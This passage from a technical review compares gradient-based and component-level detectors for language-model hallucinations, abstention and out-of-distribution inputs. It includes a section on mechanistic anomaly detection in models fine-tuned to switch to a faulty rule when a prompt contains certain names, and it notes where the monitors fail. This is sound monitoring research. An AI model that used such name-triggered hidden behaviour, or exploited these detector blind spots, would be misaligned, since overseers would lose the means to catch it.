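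Ordinary confidence could still explain part of it. A model that gives an answer a probability of 0.8 will repeat it five times about a third of the time, so the test set can contain both answers with a probability of 0.8 and answers with a probability of 0.999. The logit gradient is about 200 times as large for the first kind. EPGS may therefore detect differences in confidence that five samples are too few to reveal. Comparing EPGS with the probability of the entity's own tokens would test this, but that probability is not among the six methods.

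The theory behind EPGS also doesn't match the score. Liew and colleagues derive a link between noise and the curvature of the loss by assuming that the clean gradient is zero. But the score includes the length of that gradient as a factor, so if the assumption held exactly, every input would score zero.

The link to curvature was tested on 50 facts and 50 stubborn hallucinations from TriviaQA. The largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, was on average 2.5 times as large for the hallucinations, and it correlated with the EPGS score at 0.855. Near a confident prediction, though, the Hessian is close to the per-example Fisher matrix, which also shrinks as confidence rises. Comparing facts and hallucinations of equal probability would be more convincing, because differences in confidence could not then explain the result.

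Liew and colleagues' tests with different amounts of noise suggest that the gradient norm accounts for much of the score's performance. Entries in Llama token vectors are typically a few hundredths in size, so noise with a magnitude of 1 should leave little of the question intact. The noisy gradient would then contain little information about the original question, and the score would depend mostly on the norm of the clean gradient. Yet this setting gave the best result on Natural Questions with both models, and on SQuAD with Llama 2. They write that results vary by less than 2% across noise levels, but for Llama 2 on SQuAD the AUROC ranges from 0.692 to 0.798.

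If that reading is right, the norm in EPGS does better than Grünefeld and colleagues' norm partly because it ignores filler words, uses one block of parameters and differentiates the log-probability. Liew and colleagues warn that EPGS may flag rare but true facts, which models also tend to memorize, and that it is hard to apply to code or long reasoning, where errors can occur outside named entities.

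### Grad Detect

Kamat, Blake and Werness (2026), in *Grad Detect*, take a different approach and never use the gradient of the model's own answer. They compute the gradient for a fixed reply, "Sure" or "Unfortunately", after each question. The detector works as follows:

1. Have the model answer a set of questions, and use a second language model to label each answer correct, incorrect or "did not answer".
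2. For every question, compute the gradient of the loss on the fixed reply with respect to one weight matrix in each layer, the down-projection of its feed-forward part.
3. Average these gradients within each category to get a reference gradient for every layer.
4. For a new question, compute the cosine similarity between its gradient and each reference, layer by layer.
5. Feed the resulting table of similarities, with one row per layer, to a small four-layer transformer trained to predict the category.

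The Grad Detect experiments covered 11 models with 1 to 12 billion parameters, from the Qwen2.5, Falcon3, Gemma-3 and SmolLM3 families. The questions came from TriviaQA, TruthfulQA, SciQ (science exams) and PopQA (facts about less well-known subjects). With equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers, Grad Detect classified about 71% to 78% of the answers correctly, with AUROCs of 0.78 to 0.86. The table gives the range across all 11 models on TriviaQA.

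| Method | Trained classifier | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | No | 67.1–73.2% | 0.73–0.79 |
| Semantic entropy | No | 68.5–74.5% | 0.74–0.81 |
| Last-layer activations | Yes | 64.8–71.3% | 0.69–0.77 |
| Grad Detect, last five layers | Yes | 72.1–76.8% | 0.80–0.85 |
| Grad Detect, all layers | Yes | 73.2–77.8% | 0.81–0.86 |

Kamat and colleagues claim a gain of 3 to 8 percentage points over confidence-based methods, and their results support this. Their method's accuracy is 4.6 to 7.2 points higher than that of the maximum softmax probability, depending on the model. They also claim to beat semantic entropy by 10 to 12 points, but their results show a gain of only 3.2 to 5.8 points.

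None of the gain can come from the gradient norm, because cosine similarity ignores a gradient's length. For example, the gradients (3, 4) and (30, 40) produce the same features. Kamat and colleagues chose cosine similarity because they found that gradient size fluctuates with text length and vocabulary. If the gradient is responsible for the gain at all, their result is evidence that its direction is informative.

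Grad Detect's trained classifier may account for some of the gain, because it learns from labeled answers. The softmax probability and semantic entropy do not. Training alone doesn't guarantee better results, since the classifier trained on activations did worse than the untrained softmax probability. But that classifier used only the last layer, while Grad Detect used every layer and a different architecture. A fairer comparison would give the same transformer a table of similarities between activations and their category averages.

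This comparison matters because the gradients already contain activations. At a single token position, the gradient of a weight matrix is δaᵀ, where a is the vector of activations entering the matrix and δ is the error signal coming back from later layers. The dot product of two such gradients is

(δ · δ′)(a · a′)

Two questions that produce similar activations therefore tend to have similar gradients even if the backward pass adds little.

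Because the reply is fixed, Grad Detect scores the question rather than a particular answer, in Kang and colleagues' terms. This works in the experiments because each model always gives its most likely answer, so the question determines the answer. If a model answered the same question correctly once and incorrectly another time, Grad Detect would give the same score both times.

There are two more reasons for caution. Kamat and colleagues use half the data for reference gradients and half for training, and they describe no separate test set, although they presumably kept part of the second half for testing. They also write that the final five layers contain over 97% of the signal, measured as a share of full accuracy. The first five layers retain about 97% by the same measure, so the signal is spread through the whole network, and some of it may simply reflect the kind of question.

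### Predicting when a model will decline to answer

Grad Detect is far more accurate at predicting abstention, when the model refuses or says it does not know. Its accuracy is between 94% and 99.5% across all models and datasets. When it has to choose among right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, accuracy falls to between 72% and 77%, because right and wrong answers remain hard to separate.

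The paper reports no comparison with a simpler method for predicting abstention, such as a classifier that uses only the loss on the reply "Unfortunately". This loss is minus the log of the probability that the model gives "Unfortunately" as its first word, and the network computes it before any gradient. A model that is about to decline probably gives the word a higher probability, so the loss alone might work nearly as well. Predicting abstention is useful mainly before the model answers, because afterwards a reader can see whether it declined.

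### Transfer and independent tests

A trained detector is less useful if it works only on the kind of questions it was trained on. Kamat and colleagues do not report training on one dataset and testing on another. Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman (2026) ran this kind of test in *CrossHallu* for detectors based on internal states, using six models and questions in English and Arabic.

*CrossHallu* uses "mean probability gradient" to mean the average change in the top token's probability from one step of the answer to the next, not a parameter gradient. Alansari and colleagues used it with other probability features, which gave the least consistent results across languages and datasets. Features from the hidden states, the activations passed between layers, were the most reliable.

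How well the detectors transferred between languages depended on the model. For Phi-4-mini, the AUROC on Arabic TruthfulQA was about 0.78 whether the detector was trained in Arabic or English. For Silma, a model optimized for Arabic, it was 0.79 with Arabic training data but 0.43 with English. A detector trained on gradient directions could fail in the same way, but these experiments did not include one.

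Gradient methods for language models also lack an independent comparison like OpenOOD. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark of hallucination detectors, sorts those that use a model's internals into four kinds, none based on gradients. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), a survey, describes an earlier detector that combines gradients with embeddings, but that detector also relies on a trained classifier, so its results can't show how well the gradient norm works alone.

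Comparing scores across papers is not a reliable way to compare methods. For Llama 2 7B on TriviaQA, Grünefeld and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.56 for semantic entropy, while Liew and colleagues report 0.71. Grünefeld and colleagues used a compressed version of the model and had another language model judge the answers, while Liew and colleagues used an automatic measure of similarity to the reference answer. The 0.15 difference for the same method is larger than most of the gains these papers claim for gradients.

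### Cost

Token probabilities are almost free, because the model computes them while writing the answer. A gradient requires a backward pass, and repeated sampling requires the model to write several more answers. Kamat and colleagues timed these options for a 3-billion-parameter model on one graphics card:

| Method | Time per question |
|---|---|
| Forward pass alone | 45 ms |
| With maximum softmax probability | 47 ms |
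| With Grad Detect, last five layers | 68 ms |
| With Grad Detect, all layers | 92 ms |
| Five sampled answers | 225 ms |
| Ten sampled answers (semantic entropy) | 450 ms |

The last two figures are exactly five and ten times the first, so they seem to count each sampled answer as one forward pass. Generating an answer takes one forward pass per token, so sampling usually takes more computation than this. Grünefeld and colleagues measured 0.06 to 0.15 seconds for a gradient norm and 3 to 11 seconds for the sampling methods, not counting the time to generate the original answer. EPGS needs two forward and backward passes, plus a separate model to find the named entities.

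Gradients therefore take much less computation than sampling. In Grünefeld and colleagues' tests, however, a score based on token probabilities took less computation than the gradient norm and was more accurate. Gradients also need memory. A full gradient for a model with 7 billion parameters fills 14 gigabytes at 16-bit precision, although software can compute the norm one layer at a time and discard each layer's gradient afterwards. Users who can reach a model only through a company's online service cannot compute parameter gradients, but some services provide token probabilities.

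## Whether component-level explanations detect anomalies better than a norm

A norm combines sensitivity across a network or a layer into one number, which doesn't show which parts the sensitivity came from. Two inputs can have gradients with the same norm even though one relies on parts of the model that handle most inputs and the other on parts that are rarely active. If unfamiliar inputs tend to use rarely active parts, a detector that records the sensitivity of each part should catch some that a norm misses. It could also explain why it flagged an input, which would be useful even if it detected no more anomalies than a norm.

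No published test seems to compare how well a single parameter gradient norm and a breakdown of sensitivity into components detect anomalies using the same model and inputs. Two experiments come close. The research group EleutherAI compared gradient norms for individual attention heads with richer features in a language model, and *GAIA*, a detector for image classifiers, has results on the same network and images as GradNorm.

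### Mechanistic anomaly detection

Mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD), which Paul Christiano described in 2022, uses a model's internal features to flag inputs that the model processes in an unusual way. The detector learns what normal processing looks like from a trusted set of inputs, then scores new inputs by how far their processing departs from it. This doesn't require knowing in advance what triggers the anomaly or what the internal features mean. The goal differs from that of OOD detection because an ordinary-looking input counts as anomalous if the model reaches its answer through unusual processing, even when the answer is right.

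Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested the idea by fine-tuning Mistral 7B v0.1 and Llama 3.1 8B to answer yes-or-no questions in two ways. The questions covered arithmetic, city populations, science and other subjects. The model should answer correctly when a prompt contains a name from one group, such as Alice, and use a faulty rule of thumb when it contains a name from another group, such as Bob. The faulty rule sometimes gives the right answer anyway. They gave the detector only easy Alice-type questions with four of the names, then tested whether it could tell the two types apart on hard questions with new names.

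EleutherAI reached an average AUROC of 0.95 in an earlier version with only two names, but a detector could succeed just by flagging prompts that lacked "Alice". With more names, detection became worse or no better on every task except modular addition.

The set-up also includes anomalies that confidence might not reveal, where the faulty rule gives the same answer as the correct method. Johnston and colleagues scored these questions separately. The best detector on Mistral still had an AUROC of 0.926 on them, compared with 0.964 on questions where the answers differ.

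### Gradient norms for individual attention heads

An attention head is a part of a transformer layer that moves information between positions in the text. One set of features in these experiments estimates how much each head matters to the answer. If a is the head's output, ā is its average output, and S is the difference between the logits for "Yes" and "No", then replacing a with ā changes S by about

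(ā − a)ᵀ ∇_a S

This estimate, called attribution patching, needs only one backward pass for all the heads. EleutherAI also tried a simpler feature, the norm of each head's gradient, presumably the length of ∇_a S.

The norm leaves out the gradient's direction, which the estimate uses. Suppose the gradient for a head is (3, 4), so its norm is 5 regardless of ā − a. If ā − a is (1, 0), the estimated change in S from replacing the head's output is 3. If ā − a is (4, −3), the estimated change is zero, although the output moves much further.

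EleutherAI's *MAD research update* gives results for both kinds of feature on Mistral. The table shows AUROCs averaged over the layers, and all three columns use the Mahalanobis distance from the trusted examples as the anomaly score. Textual inference means judging whether one sentence follows from another, and the hemisphere task is to identify which half of the globe a city is in.

| Task | Gradient norm per head | Estimated effect per head | Activations |
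|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.509 | 0.856 | 0.900 |
| Multiplication | 0.644 | 0.746 | 0.869 |
| Modular addition | 0.580 | 0.677 | 0.885 |
| Hemisphere | 0.694 | 0.759 | 0.821 |
| Textual inference | 0.819 | 0.828 | 0.546 |

The estimated effects beat the norms on all five tasks, though only negligibly on textual inference. Plain activations, which require no gradient, do best on the other four tasks.

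EleutherAI also ran an "offline" comparison, in which the detector can use the whole set of unlabeled test questions to look for directions in which they vary more than the trusted questions do. With the same scoring rule for all features, the AUROC averaged over all tasks was 0.688 for the gradient norms, 0.791 or 0.840 for the estimated effects (depending on the version), and 0.936 for activations.

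This is the best available evidence that a description of the parts detects anomalies better than their sensitivity norms do, but it isn't quite the comparison needed. The detector received a separate norm for each head and tested whether the pattern of norms was unusual, not whether their total was large. A single total could do better or worse. The gradients also appear to be taken with respect to activations instead of parameters.

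The norms did better at the last layer alone than on average over layers, with AUROCs of 0.939 on addition and 0.936 on textual inference. The estimated effects, with all layers combined, scored 0.908 on textual inference. But EleutherAI chose the last layer because it had the best average AUROC across the tasks, and a user without labeled anomalies could not choose a layer this way.

### Richer features against plain activations

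Most of Johnston and colleagues' experiments compare different component-level features with activations. One set of features comes from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network that rewrites an activation vector as a combination of a few active features, called latents, from a large learned set. Researchers hope that each latent corresponds to a recognizable concept. One of the SAE scores counts the latents that are active for a test question but were never active for any trusted question.

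The table gives average AUROCs over all tasks for detectors that use only trusted examples before the test. The local outlier factor measures how isolated a point is compared with its neighbors.

| Features and score | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Activations, local outlier factor | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Activations, Mahalanobis | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Attributions, local outlier factor | 0.850 | 0.730 |
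| Attributions, Mahalanobis | 0.827 | 0.639 |
| SAE, count of new latents | not tested | 0.737 |
| SAE, Mahalanobis without correlations | not tested | 0.729 |

The richer features barely improve detection on Mistral and slightly worsen it on Llama. EleutherAI's earlier update reports 0.871 for activations with the Mahalanobis score on Mistral, so differences of a few hundredths mean little. EleutherAI's *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update* also concludes that none of its new methods consistently beat activation-only baselines.

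The SAE result is especially disappointing for anyone who expects interpretable features to improve detection. Across tasks and layers, the AUROCs of the count of new latents and of the Mahalanobis score on activations had a correlation of 0.99, so the two methods succeeded and failed on the same tasks. This may not have been a fair test of SAEs, though, because the SAE was trained on data from the original Llama model, before the fine-tuning that introduced the faulty rules, and might lack latents for whatever the fine-tuning added. EleutherAI's *MAD research update 2* also reports that the SAE covered only two layers.

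Attributions add more independent information, since their AUROCs correlated at only 0.60 with those of activations. On textual inference with Mistral, attributions scored 0.957 with the local outlier factor, against 0.513 for activations. On judging sentiment with Llama, the best attribution-based detector scored 0.741 and activations at most 0.541. Attributions can therefore find anomalies that activations miss, but joining the two feature sets did not raise the overall average.

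### The tasks on which every detector failed

The average AUROCs combine near-perfect and near-random results. This table gives the best result for each task among detectors that saw only trusted examples, with scores combined across all layers.

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Population | 0.987 | 0.581 |
| Hemisphere | 0.952 | 0.583 |
| Textual inference | 0.957 | 0.558 |
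| Science questions (SciQ) | 0.642 | 0.572 |

No detector succeeded on SciQ with either model, partly because of the data. More than 99% of the easy questions have the answer "true" and more than 99% of the hard ones have the answer "false", so even normal test questions differ greatly from the trusted ones.

Three of the detection failures on Llama are weak evidence about the detectors. On SciQ, hemisphere and textual inference, the model had not learned to treat the two groups of names differently on the test questions, so there was no anomalous behavior to detect. The population task is a real failure, because Llama did use the faulty rule there and the detectors stayed close to chance. The label shift that the population questions share with SciQ can't fully explain this failure, since detection worked on Mistral with the same questions.

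The update suggests a simpler explanation, which is that features computed from activations carry little useful information when the two ways of answering barely separate in those activations. EleutherAI divided the squared distance between the average activations for Alice-type and Bob-type prompts by the total variance of the activations. This ratio predicted the Mahalanobis score's performance very well, and it was lower for Llama than for Mistral. EleutherAI found the results discouraging enough to give the work a lower priority.

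Neither Johnston and colleagues nor EleutherAI reports the probability of the model's own answer as a baseline. The closest test measures how far the answer shifts when the prompt is rephrased, and it scored 0.506 on Mistral. Llama was less confident than Mistral on the non-arithmetic tasks, so a comparison with confidence would have been useful.

### GAIA

*GAIA* (2023) applies a similar idea to images. An attribution map highlights the parts of an image that contributed most to a classifier's prediction, and many methods build it from the derivatives of a class logit with respect to the network's internal feature maps. *GAIA* starts from the observation that these derivatives look different for unfamiliar images. It has two versions:

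- GAIA-Z computes the share of derivatives in each channel of a feature map that are not zero. Unfamiliar images have far fewer zeros, so a high share is suspicious.
- GAIA-A averages the derivatives in each channel of the inner layers, then divides by the square root of a similar average at the last layer.

GAIA-Z ignores the size of the derivatives. Suppose a channel has four derivatives, (0.5, 0, 0, 0) for one image and (0.01, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01) for another. The first vector is 25 times as long, but GAIA-Z scores the second image as more anomalous because all four of its derivatives are nonzero.

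The main results use the ResNetv2-101 and the four OOD collections from GradNorm's original test. ASH-B is a version of the activation-shaping method ASH.

| Detector | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 77.0% | 0.793 |
| Energy | 71.0% | 0.827 |
| GradNorm | 54.7% | 0.863 |
| GAIA-Z | 52.9% | 0.869 |
| GAIA-A | 37.4% | 0.919 |
| ASH-B | 32.2% | 0.934 |

GAIA-A clearly beats GradNorm, but ASH-B, which uses no gradient, beats both. *GAIA* argues against ASH that it is very sensitive to its settings. GAIA-Z only slightly beats GradNorm on average, although it reaches an AUROC of 0.979 on textures.

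On smaller images, GAIA-Z does much better. With a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10, GAIA-Z has an average FPR95 of 3.3%, compared with 26.4% for a version of ASH and 64.3% for GradNorm. The advantage can disappear when the unfamiliar images resemble the familiar ones. With a Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-100 and tested on TinyImageNet, GAIA-Z has an AUROC of 0.734, compared with 0.778 for the maximum softmax probability.

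These results support using patterns in the derivatives more than they support using components. *GAIA* puts the value for every layer and channel into a matrix, then takes the Frobenius norm of that matrix as the final score, so the comparison with GradNorm is between two norms of different quantities. GAIA does not model which channels are normally active, so it can't detect an image that activates an unusual set of channels by the usual amount.

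Part of GAIA-A's success also comes from confidence. Its last-layer term uses the sum of all the classes' log-probabilities, which has the same gradient as GradNorm's loss up to a constant factor. The last-layer term alone has an AUROC of 0.845 and the inner-layer term alone has 0.846, while their ratio reaches 0.919.

*GAIA* reports that its method works less well on vision transformers and attributes this to the difficulty of applying existing attribution methods to those networks.

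### Anomalies that do not affect the prediction

Attributions miss unusual features that don't affect the logits. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet has 2,048 features before its last layer but only 1,000 logits, so at least 1,048 independent directions in feature space have no effect on any logit. The derivative of every logit along these directions is zero, so an attribution method gives them no importance, however unusual the features are there.

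Zöngür and colleagues found that such directions, together with others that barely affect the output, separate far-OOD images from familiar ones better than the full activations do. They argue that training pulls the features of every image, familiar or not, toward the known classes, but only in directions that affect the loss. The remaining directions therefore represent the input with less distortion. For near-OOD images, however, activation shaping works better when it uses only the directions that do affect the output.

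An explanation of a prediction can miss an abnormality that played no part in the network's answer, however plain it is in the image. The last-layer parameter gradient still covers the feature directions that did not affect the answer, because it contains the whole feature vector h, but its norm mixes them with all the others.

### Where uncertainty can be observed in a language model

*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) is the most systematic comparison for detecting wrong answers. It distinguishes four places to measure uncertainty: the updates that individual attention heads and feed-forward networks add to the hidden state, the hidden state itself, the probabilities of the next token, and the meanings of complete answers. Each can be computed from the one before, and each step loses information. For example, the normalization before the output layer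 removes the length of the hidden state, so that length cannot be recovered from the token probabilities.

In principle, the components contain all the information in the other three. To test how much of it is usable, Liang and colleagues trained probes (small classifiers) to predict whether an answer was correct. They started with features from 20 sampled answers and added the other kinds one at a time. The table gives AUROCs for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on two sets of factual questions.

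| Features available to the probe | Qwen, TriviaQA | Qwen, PopQA | Llama, TriviaQA | Llama, PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meanings of answers | 0.871 | 0.922 | 0.882 | 0.893 |
| + token probabilities | 0.884 | 0.929 | 0.894 | 0.899 |
| + hidden states | 0.908 | 0.965 | 0.899 | 0.907 |
| + individual components | 0.910 | 0.960 | 0.900 | 0.913 |

Hidden states help noticeably with Qwen and a little with Llama. Adding the components changes the AUROC by −0.005 to 0.006 here, and by at most 0.009 in any of the nine model-dataset combinations. On multiple-choice questions, adding all the internal features to the meanings raises the AUROC by at most 0.011.

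Hidden states improved on token probabilities most for confident errors, which gradient norms for the model's own answer tend to miss. However, every probe became less accurate as the model's confidence rose.

Liang and colleagues recorded the model's computation without changing any part of it, so their experiment shows where a probe can read a signal about correctness, but does not establish which components cause errors or where the uncertainty arises. They also split Qwen's hidden state into directions that strongly affect the token logits and directions that affect them weakly. The weak directions predicted correctness well by themselves, but adding them to the strong ones barely improved the prediction. A part of the model can therefore carry information about errors that a detector already gets from other parts.

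The probes also learned from labeled answers, which a gradient norm does not need. Liang and colleagues tested an existing method for each of the four places, and none did better than the corresponding probe. The method furthest behind its probe was a reduced version of RAUQ, which uses one attention head per layer. None of the four kinds of feature is a gradient, so we can't use these results to compare a sensitivity norm with components.

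### Explaining why an input was flagged

A detector can use a model's components without explaining anything. The Mahalanobis distance on activations is a single number, and MAD is designed to work without an understanding of what the model is doing. A plain gradient norm, however, can give a rough explanation. Its square is the sum of the squared L2 norms for each layer, which shows which layer contributed most. This locates where the model is sensitive but doesn't explain what that part of the model does.

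SAE latents could help explain why an input is flagged. Counting new latents also produces a list of them, and a researcher could look up what usually activates each one. Johnston and colleagues report only the AUROCs, but such a list would help show what their detectors found. The model has to represent which group a name belongs to in order to answer differently for the two groups. A detector with an AUROC of 1.000 may have found that representation instead of the faulty reasoning that follows from it. Either could produce the same score, but only a detector of faulty reasoning would be useful when no name reveals the anomaly.

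In one attempt to find the parts responsible, EleutherAI took pairs of prompts that differed only in the name and estimated the effect of replacing the signal along each connection in the Alice version with the signal from the Bob version. In several datasets, the connection between the feed-forward parts of the last two layers seemed to play a large role in switching between the two ways of answering. This method is closer to an explanation than any of the detection scores because it estimates the effect of an intervention. But it requires matching examples of normal and anomalous behavior, so it can help explain a known anomaly but cannot detect a new one.
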